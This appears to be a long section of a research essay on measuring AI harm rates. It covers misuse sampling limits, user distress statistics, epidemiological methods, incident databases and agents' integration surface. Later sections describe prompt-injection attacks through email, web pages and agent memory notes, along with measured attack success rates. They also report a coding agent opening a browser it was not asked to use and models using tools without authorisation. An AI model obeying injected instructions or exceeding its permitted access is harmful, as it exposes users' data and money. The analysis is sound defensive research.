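OpenAI says these experiments could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles an estimated 4.4 billion messages a day, so a behaviour just under that limit could occur about 22,000 times a day. Developers still need attack testing, or methods such as extreme-value forecasting, for failures this rare.

The sample also omits much real use. Williams and colleagues studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, and only conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data. The main study excluded business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People with something to hide may well prefer a Temporary Chat, so the measured rate of misuse could be too low. These exclusions also make it unsafe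 to multiply the rates by the total traffic of OpenAI's models.

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The team tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which would misbehave less. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

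### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Some published rates come from live conversations but describe the users rather than the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The table converts the percentages using that figure and the earlier estimate of 26 messages per user per week.

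| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 10 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 6 million |

If the shares have not changed, the numbers of people would be 50% higher with today's 1.2 billion weekly users, at about 1.8 million, 840,000 and 1.8 million. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

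None of these figures is a failure rate. A person who writes about suicide may get a careful reply and a helpline number, and might have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT. The labels are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and one false alarm per 10,000 messages would account for the entire 0.01% for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

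OpenAI said that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how often such replies occurred. Williams and colleagues later gave rates from real use for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These rates work out to about 37,000 replies per billion with unsafe help on self-harm, 52,000 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 321,000 that encouraged emotional reliance. If the self-harm rate applied to all of ChatGPT's estimated 31 billion weekly messages, there would be about 1.1 million unsafe replies a week. This is only a rough illustration, because the study excluded a lot of traffic.

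Dividing the rate of bad replies by the rate of messages showing distress does not show how often ChatGPT fails a person in trouble. For emotional reliance, this would give 32 bad replies for every 30 messages that show attachment, a failure rate above 100%. The two rates come from different months, models and samples, and a reply can also encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it.

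### Distorted beliefs and decisions in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied harms that develop over a whole conversation. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for exchanges that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation might be rated severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

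They also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. To show the rates at scale, they imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which is not an estimate of Claude's traffic. The weekly numbers below use the same assumption. The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary.

| Label | Rate | Conversations a week |
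|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 530,000 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 330,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 120,000 |
| Evidence of distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 340,000 |
| Evidence of distorted actions | 0.018% | 130,000 |

These are numbers of conversations, and one person may account for many of them. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not come back and say so. For distorted beliefs, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error.

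Grading errors could be much larger. More than 95% of the automated ratings were within one level of a human's, but many could still be one level too high. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the grader had rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the cases rated severe. The initial filter caused some undercounting, because it missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

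The rates also depend on what people talk about. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of Claude's traffic, so a chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved identically on every topic.

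Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The cause could be a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, so a developer that relied on user ratings to find the problem would probably miss it. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

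## User populations: what epidemiology counts

Most published rates from live conversations, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, count replies or conversations. They don't show how many people were harmed or how heavily they had used the chatbot. Epidemiologists count people and the time each person spends at risk. With the same methods, an assessor could tell whether a harm falls mostly on many users at slight risk or on a few at great risk.

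### Rates, relative risk and dose

The basic measure is the incidence rate:

**incidence rate = new cases ÷ person-time at risk**

If researchers follow 10,000 users for six months and 30 of them develop a problem, the rate is 30 per 5,000 person-years, or 6 per 1,000. For a chatbot, user-days might be a better unit than person-years, and the choice can change a comparison. Suppose two services each have a million monthly users and 100 cases a month, but people open the first every day and the second once a month. Their rates per user are the same, but the first service's rate per user-day is a thirtieth of the second's.

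Relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. A relative risk of 10 could mean a rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, or from 1% to 10%, so it gives no idea of the number of cases. For that, epidemiologists also need p, the share of the population that is exposed. The population attributable fraction combines the two:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]**

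The formula compares the population's average risk with and without the exposure. If unexposed people have a risk of r, the average is r × [1 + p(RR − 1)] with the exposure and r without it. Dividing the difference by the first average gives the share of cases that would disappear without the exposure, but only if the exposure causes the extra risk. This share is 20% when p = 50% and the relative risk is 1.5, and about 8% when p = 1% and the relative risk is 10.

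Dose is the amount of exposure each person gets, such as messages a day or hours a week. If harm rises in proportion to dose, an assessor needs only the total use, because a thousand people using a chatbot for one hour each have the same expected harm as one person using it for a thousand hours. If harm begins only above some level of use, the total is misleading, because adding light users raises it without adding harm. Some of the worst reported harms may occur only with heavy use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that people whose suicides made the news had often confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages.

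### Many people at small risk

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. He used Down's syndrome as an example. Mothers under 30 have the lowest risk of having a baby with the condition, but there are so many of them that they have half of all such babies. Mothers aged 40 and over, who have the highest risk, account for only 13%.

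Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's million users have ten times the ordinary risk of some harm, and that the ordinary risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The 10,000 high-risk users have 10 cases a year, and the other 990,000 have 99. The high-risk group accounts for 10 of 109 cases, or about 9%. The attributable fraction is about 8%, because one of those 10 cases would have happened at the ordinary risk.

A developer could protect the vulnerable group, which Rose calls the high-risk strategy, or make the product a little safer for everyone, which he calls the population strategy. In this example, halving the vulnerable group's risk would prevent 5 cases a year, while cutting everyone's risk by 5% would prevent slightly more. The high-risk strategy also requires the developer to identify the vulnerable users, and Rose found that even doctors with test results were poor at predicting which patients would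 fall ill. He didn't think the two strategies usually competed, but he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that affect everyone.

Rose also saw that the effect of a universal exposure is hard to detect. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. People's risk would differ only because their susceptibility did. Similarly, once nearly every teenager uses a chatbot, a study of distressed teenagers would find plenty of personal risk factors but could easily miss an effect of the chatbot on all of them. To detect that effect, researchers would have to compare places or periods with different levels of use, or different models.

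### What an average hides

In the same example, each of the 10,000 people in the high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm a year, while the average across all users is about 1 in 9,000. An assessor who weights models only by total cases could overlook this group.

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a safety rating depends on who receives the advice. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once given a client's profile.

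Without a profile, the average rating was about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when rated for highly vulnerable clients. This was true for all three models and both subjects. Kempermann and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less would suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who had just finished treatment for anorexia.

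In practice, people often mention their circumstances, so the team added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. For the most vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without seeing the profile. Ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to share, largely because the two lists were nearly the same.

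The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. They had also asked the professionals to describe the risks each client would face from unsafe advice, so the profiles may have biased o3 toward lower ratings. But the direction of the effect is very plausible, and it would barely change a population average. If 1% of users were highly vulnerable, a two-point drop for them would lower the average rating by 0.02.

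### How drug regulators tie evidence to use

Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common standards through a body called ICH. Its E1 guideline sets out how many people should take a new drug before approval, if the drug is for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. The US Food and Drug Administration published the guideline as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), and the European Medicines Agency still lists it as current on its page *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

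| Length of treatment | Patients | What the numbers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short-term | About 1,500 | Side effects that appear in about 1% of patients within three months |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Whether side effects in 0.5% to 5% of patients appear late or change over time |
| One year | 100 | If no serious side effect occurs, the yearly rate is probably no more than 3% |

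The last row comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 100). Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 1,500 patients would have a 78% chance of including at least one case, but a single case seldom shows that the drug caused it.

The guideline allows fewer patients when few people will ever need the drug. It may require more when the benefit is small or when only a fraction of those treated will benefit, as with preventive drugs for healthy people. It doesn't list a large number of future patients as a reason for a bigger trial, so the standard 1,500 could apply both to a drug that 100,000 people will take and to one that 50 million will take.

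Vaccines show why wide use can call for bigger trials. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, compared with 1 of about 4,600 in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Within a year of approval, after more than a million doses, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the extra risk at around 1 in 10,000.

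The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. About half, or roughly 30,000, received the vaccine, which is enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 if none of them has a given side effect.

The 15 reports suggested that the vaccine might cause intussusception but couldn't prove it, because some infants develop the condition without any vaccine. Investigators therefore compared infants with and without the condition, and found a much higher risk in the two weeks after the first dose. Such follow-up can also reduce the evidence needed before approval. Japan accepted data from as few as 500 patients under the E1 guideline because it required surveillance after approval.

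### AI incidents without a denominator

Public databases of AI incidents are like the 15 reports without the follow-up study. They list cases, mostly from the news, but don't show how many people used the system without trouble. Epidemiologists call a case count without a denominator a floating numerator. If 73% of hang-gliding accidents happen between 11 am and 3 pm, the likely reason is that most people fly then. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that an AI model with more users may collect more failures without being any less reliable.

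The counts also depend on who publishes data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single research site, and it warns that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. Mengesha and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries implied two such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries. One was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a company that disclosed nothing would look much safer.

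California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision and the total miles driven, so incident counts for these cars can be checked against official records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers other states and cars with a human supervising. Even so, dividing the database's counts by miles driven would not give a reliable accident rate.

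Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents by the miles driven. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. They conclude that growth in driving, not rising danger, accounts for the incidents. But chance could easily have produced the fall in the rate (p = 0.27), so the data don't show that the cars became safer.

Chatbot companies don't publish usage data as complete as California's mileage data, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate usage. They assumed that 0.15% of weekly US users discuss suicide or self-harm, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, and multiplied this by the estimated number of chatbot users each month. For the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's test results for successive models.

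| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Of these, with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The number of harmful conversations rose even as the average conversation became safer, which no count of incidents could have shown. The totals are much less certain than the trend. OpenAI's test results came from deliberately challenging conversations, and ordinary ones may go better. Mengesha and colleagues also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave much worse. Allowing for errors in the estimates, they found a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

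*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, similarly finds that use of AI as a whole is growing substantially faster than incidents. Its incident index combines actual harms with lawsuits and misuse that companies blocked, so the finding is weak evidence that AI is getting safer per use.

### Adjusting attack counts by downloads and citations

Comparing models requires a denominator for each. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues tried to build one from public data. They used four signs of a model family's popularity: downloads of its main software library, downloads of the model, downloads of ready-made packages for running it, and yearly citations of its original paper. They put the four on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result to run from 0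 to 1. They then divided each family's attack count by this weight.

| Model family | Attacks, 2023–2025 | Weight | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 218 | 0.92 | 237 |
| Stable Diffusion (makes images) | 144 | 0.77 | 187 |
| LLaMA-2 | 89 | 0.61 | 146 |
| CLIP (matches images to text) | 51 | 0.34 | 150 |
| LoRA-BERT (customised older language models) | 37 | 0.19 | 195 |

LoRA-BERT rises from fifth place to second. The GPT models stay first because they had 5.9 times as many attacks as LoRA-BERT and their weight is only 4.8 times as large. If people used them more than 5.9 times as much as LoRA-BERT, they would drop below it. The true ratio of use could be in the thousands. The four signs miss most use of the GPT models, because OpenAI has never released GPT-4 for download and ChatGPT conversations don't add to any of the four.

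The formula alone can also make an unpopular model look extremely dangerous. Scaling always gives the least popular family a weight of zero, so Foundjem and colleagues add 0.0001 to every weight to avoid dividing by zero. A single attack on that family would therefore give an adjusted count of 10,000, about 42 times that of the GPT models.

Foundjem and colleagues report that leaving out any one of the four signs moves the top five models by at most one place. Their published lists don't support this. BERT is first in one list and fifth in another, but if each list had moved it by at most one place, its ranks could differ by no more than two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first in the main results, are missing from all four lists, while GPT-J and PaLM-2 are in the lists but not in the main results. Dividing by use is a sound idea, but these adjusted counts don't reliably identify the most vulnerable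 models.

### Changing models, self-chosen doses and attackers

Even with good data on use, methods from medicine would not fully transfer to AI models. A drug stays the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. But OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, less time than the one-year follow-up in the E1 guideline.

Averages over long periods can mislead. In their self-harm estimate, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% from then until October, and 8% after that. They estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Their figures imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week at the start and 29,000 at the end. The yearly totals show a 70% increase, although the weekly number had fallen back to about where it began. Mengesha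 and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

People choose how much they use a chatbot, unlike a drug dose, which a doctor prescribes or a trial assigns at random. Someone who is lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more for that reason, so heavy users could have more problems than light users even if the chatbot did no harm, or helped. An attributable fraction calculated from such data would wrongly include problems that people already had. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning some volunteers to use a chatbot less, but they could not study harms as rare and serious as suicide this way.

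Attackers are even harder to count. They hide, and most failed attempts go unreported, so both the number of attacks and the success rate are unknown. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling. They did classify voice-cloning fraud, but only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people criminals had targeted. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them, so a success rate measured last month may not apply to the next campaign.

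## Integration surface: tools, permissions and connected systems

Two people can use the same model for an hour a day and face very different risks if one only asks it questions and the other lets it read their email, edit their files and pay their bills. The second person has given the model a larger integration surface, which is the set of tools, data sources, accounts and other systems it can read from or act on, along with its permissions in each. Developers call a model an agent when it can use tools to take actions.

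The integration surface has five parts. The table compares them for two versions of a hypothetical email assistant.

| Part | Can only summarise | Can also send and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted material it reads | Incoming mail | Incoming mail |
| Private data it can see | The mailbox | The mailbox and payment details |
| What it can change | Nothing | Sends messages, moves money |
| How long it acts without approval | Until the user reads the summary | Possibly for hours |
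| Who or what relies on its output | The user | The user, recipients, the bank, other people's assistants |

The main threat to an assistant connected to tools and other systems is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. What the model reads determines who can attempt an attack, and what it can see and change determines how much an attacker could gain. Requiring a person to approve the model's actions gives them a chance to stop an attack in time. If other systems act on the model's output, the damage can spread beyond the user.

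The parts matter most in combination. If the assistant reads only files that its owner wrote, outsiders can't instruct it. If it reads hostile mail but can't send anything, it can't forward the owner's secrets to the attacker. Web browsing is risky because it adds both hostile material and ways to act on it. Anthropic explains in an article on prompt injection defences that any page, advertisement or embedded document may carry an attack, and that a browser agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

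A model's integration surface can't be inferred from its capability or its reach. A mediocre model with an administrator's password can delete someone's files, which a far better model in a plain chat window can't do. But capability can widen the surface. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a page had an unwanted scroll bar, then left his computer. He came back to see it open his Firefox browser and go to the page, although he had not told it to use a browser. An agent with permission to run commands can do anything it can work out how to do with them, so a list of its official tools may understate its integration surface.

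### Assessing the model, the application and its authority together

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, propose that assessors rate a combination of model, application and authority, not the model alone. Their survey, published in June, describes each deployment by six components:

- the model or models
- the software that assembles the prompt and its context
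- the data sources the system can access
- its tools and connections to other systems
- the authority people have delegated to it
- human oversight and plans for responding to incidents

Two deployments of one model can differ in all but the first of these. Natanzi and Tang then express the risk of a deployment as a function of five quantities:

**risk = f(exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, defence maturity, observability)**

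Feasibility covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs. Defence maturity is how well the safeguards have performed in testing, and observability is whether the organisation can reconstruct an incident afterwards. Exposure measures how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. This definition combines reach with part of the integration surface, so an assessor who also multiplied the result by the number of users would count users twice.

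Natanzi and Tang don't specify the function f, so their formula can't show whether a chatbot with a million users is riskier than a payment agent with a thousand. The scoring system for agents from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, does produce a number. Natanzi and Tang instead rank common deployments by judgement. A public chatbot without tools gets medium priority despite its large exposure, because it has few direct effects on the outside world. Email agents, coding assistants that can run commands, and assistants that search a company's private documents all get high priority. Natanzi and Tang consider tool access and authority better predictors of risk than model size in many cases. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

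The six components are still useful as a record of what an evaluation covered. Natanzi and Tang add questions for a review before deployment that can't be answered from a per-prompt failure rate, such as which actions are irreversible and whether users see an accurate preview of an action before they approve it.

### An email assistant with a million users

Suppose the assistant reads 50 outside messages a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed:

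**50 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.18 compromises per user per year**

If the attacks are independent, each user has about a 17% chance of at least one compromise in a year. A million users would suffer 500 compromises a day, even though the assistant handles 99.999% of messages safely.

Permissions largely determine the harm per failure, although this calculation omits them. If the assistant can only summarise, an attacker might make it leave out a warning or recommend a fraudulent link, but the user can still notice. If it can also send email and make payments, the attacker might get the contents of the mailbox or the user's money. Suppose a compromise costs $1 on average when the assistant can only summarise and $300 when it can also send and pay. The same 500 compromises a day would then cost $500 in the first case and $150,000 in the second.

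Unlike most misuse, prompt injection grows with ordinary use, because each person who connects a mailbox gives attackers another target. It may even grow faster than the number of users, since a popular assistant is worth more effort to attackers.

The 500 a day is an average. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Compromises could therefore happen in bursts, which insurers call correlated losses.

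### Measured rates for coding, computer use and browsing

The example assumes that 1% of attacks succeed. Measured rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the setting, the attacker and the safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on coding, browsing and "computer use", in which the model operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan.

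The table shows results with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards were probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, extra safeguards | Scenarios broken, extra safeguards |
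|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic considers the Shade tests harsher than real conditions. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it attacks, whereas real attackers rarely know the target's set-up and risk being detected each time they try. The browser test found no failures in 110 scenarios, but by the rule of three, up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

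Computer use is sometimes more dangerous than coding. Gray Swan also has a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions. Fable 5.1 did worst on it in computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts in a coding environment all failed, while a single attempt in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time.

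The order was reversed again in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), which tested hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, but up to 100% of those on a coding benchmark did. Saban argues that developers have hardened their models mainly in the browser, where researchers attack them most. If so, a low attack success rate in one setting is poor evidence about another, and assessors need to test each separately.

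The strength of the attacker matters at least as much as the setting. Against the earlier version of Shade, Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5, with attack success rates of 2.7% and 9.7%. Against the stronger version, the rates were 91% and 87%. Better attacks also succeeded far more often against browser agents in *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), a benchmark that tested agents running on seven models. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and adapt each one, the rate rose to 31% for Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

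In Anthropic's own browser test, attacks had succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2 of 110 scenarios. The test used attacks developed against an older model and allowed ten attempts at each scenario, so it measured resistance to a much weaker attacker. Both figures are correct, but an assessor who used the lower one in the email calculation would be assuming that attackers don't adapt.

Comparisons between developers need similar care. On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for the best model from another company (Gemini 3.7 Flash), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers, and the others through public services that may have had extra safeguards. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate as 2.0%, from that model's own system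 card, but the September card gives it as 4.8%, after Gray Swan's benchmark grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

### A safeguard that sent attacks to a weaker model

The coding results for Fable 5.1 are a good reason to assess the whole deployment. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that passes requests resembling hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests, and Anthropic found that every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a compromise.

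The classifier may have passed along the most aggressive attacks, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them either. But the classifier, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, had apparently made another kind easier. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.1 without it could have missed this serious weakness in the product people use.

### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who fails can try again. VentureBeat reports that in the computer-use test of Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain after 30. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others.

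When successes are rare and scattered, the chance of at least one success rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 5 of 7,124 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. The chance of at least one success was 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15.

Someone who sends one email to a million strangers gets a single attempt at each, so the email calculation should use the single-attempt rate. A spy who wants one executive's mailbox can send many different messages over several months, so the rate after many attempts is a better guide to that executive's risk.

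### What the attacker wants the agent to do

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks against Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of cases when they only had to change the agent's answer, but in 7.9% when they had to make the agent change something in an application. The gap was also wide for GPT-5.5, at 81% and 29%, but much narrower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 97% and 84%.

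A lower attack success rate partly offsets the danger of wider permissions. In the email example, a compromise did 300 times as much damage when the assistant could send emails and make payments. If attackers also succeeded only a fifth as often, as with Sonnet 5, the total damage would still be about 60 times as high.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks that use the notes coding agents keep between sessions. Hostile instructions in these notes can affect tasks long after the agent first read them. In ten trials of each attack, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never gave away passwords or other credentials. But nearly all the models often used tools without authorisation, and GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's chosen payment card every time. Ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. Still, the results differed so much between actions that an average would be of little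 use to someone deciding which permissions to grant.

### How much access people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed figures on permissions. It covers 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or looking up a record. Claude classified almost half of the calls as software engineering.

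About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, but that figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes wrongly detected human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are less reassuring for whole tasks than for single calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly across calls, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share of such tasks that include one would be lower. Anthropic can't measure that share because it has no reliable way to link the calls from a customer's agent into sessions. People were less involved in complex work, with a human role in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for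 the simplest.

In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, people gave the agent more freedom with experience. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may work well for code, which people can test and correct before release, but it's little help after the agent has sent an email.

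The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The data on approval are already out of date. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace user approval as the default on most subscription plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October, the company extended this default to most of its other Claude apps.

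Anthropic's tests found that an automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, though an assessor might count replacing manual review with this check as a loss of human oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention. A risk assessment should therefore give credit based on the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, whether the reviewer is a person or a program, and not for the presence of an approval button.

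### Whether developers can answer for the integration surface

A developer might object that it doesn't control which tools and permissions a model is given. Customers choose them, and a developer that sells access through an API often can't see them. Anthropic, for example, can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, or whether a person later reviews an agent's work. If a regulator gave a model a worse rating because one customer had connected it to a payroll system, the developer would be held responsible for the customer's decision.

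This is a good objection to giving a model one rating for every use, but developers control more of the integration surface than it implies. Anthropic sells its own agents for coding, browsing and office work, and sets their default permissions. It also supplies safeguards. In the test with the stronger Shade, probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. Anthropic describes agents' autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

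Developers and deployers can also each supply the figures they know, and both sets are needed to work out the email assistant's 500 compromises a day. The developer can measure how often hostile messages succeed, with and without safeguards and for each kind of action. The company that deploys the assistant knows how many outside messages it reads, can estimate how many are hostile, and decides whether the assistant may send email or make payments.

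An outside assessor could check some of the deployer's figures. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. The code may not show what the agent's login allows it to do in a connected account, so the assessor would also need the account settings.

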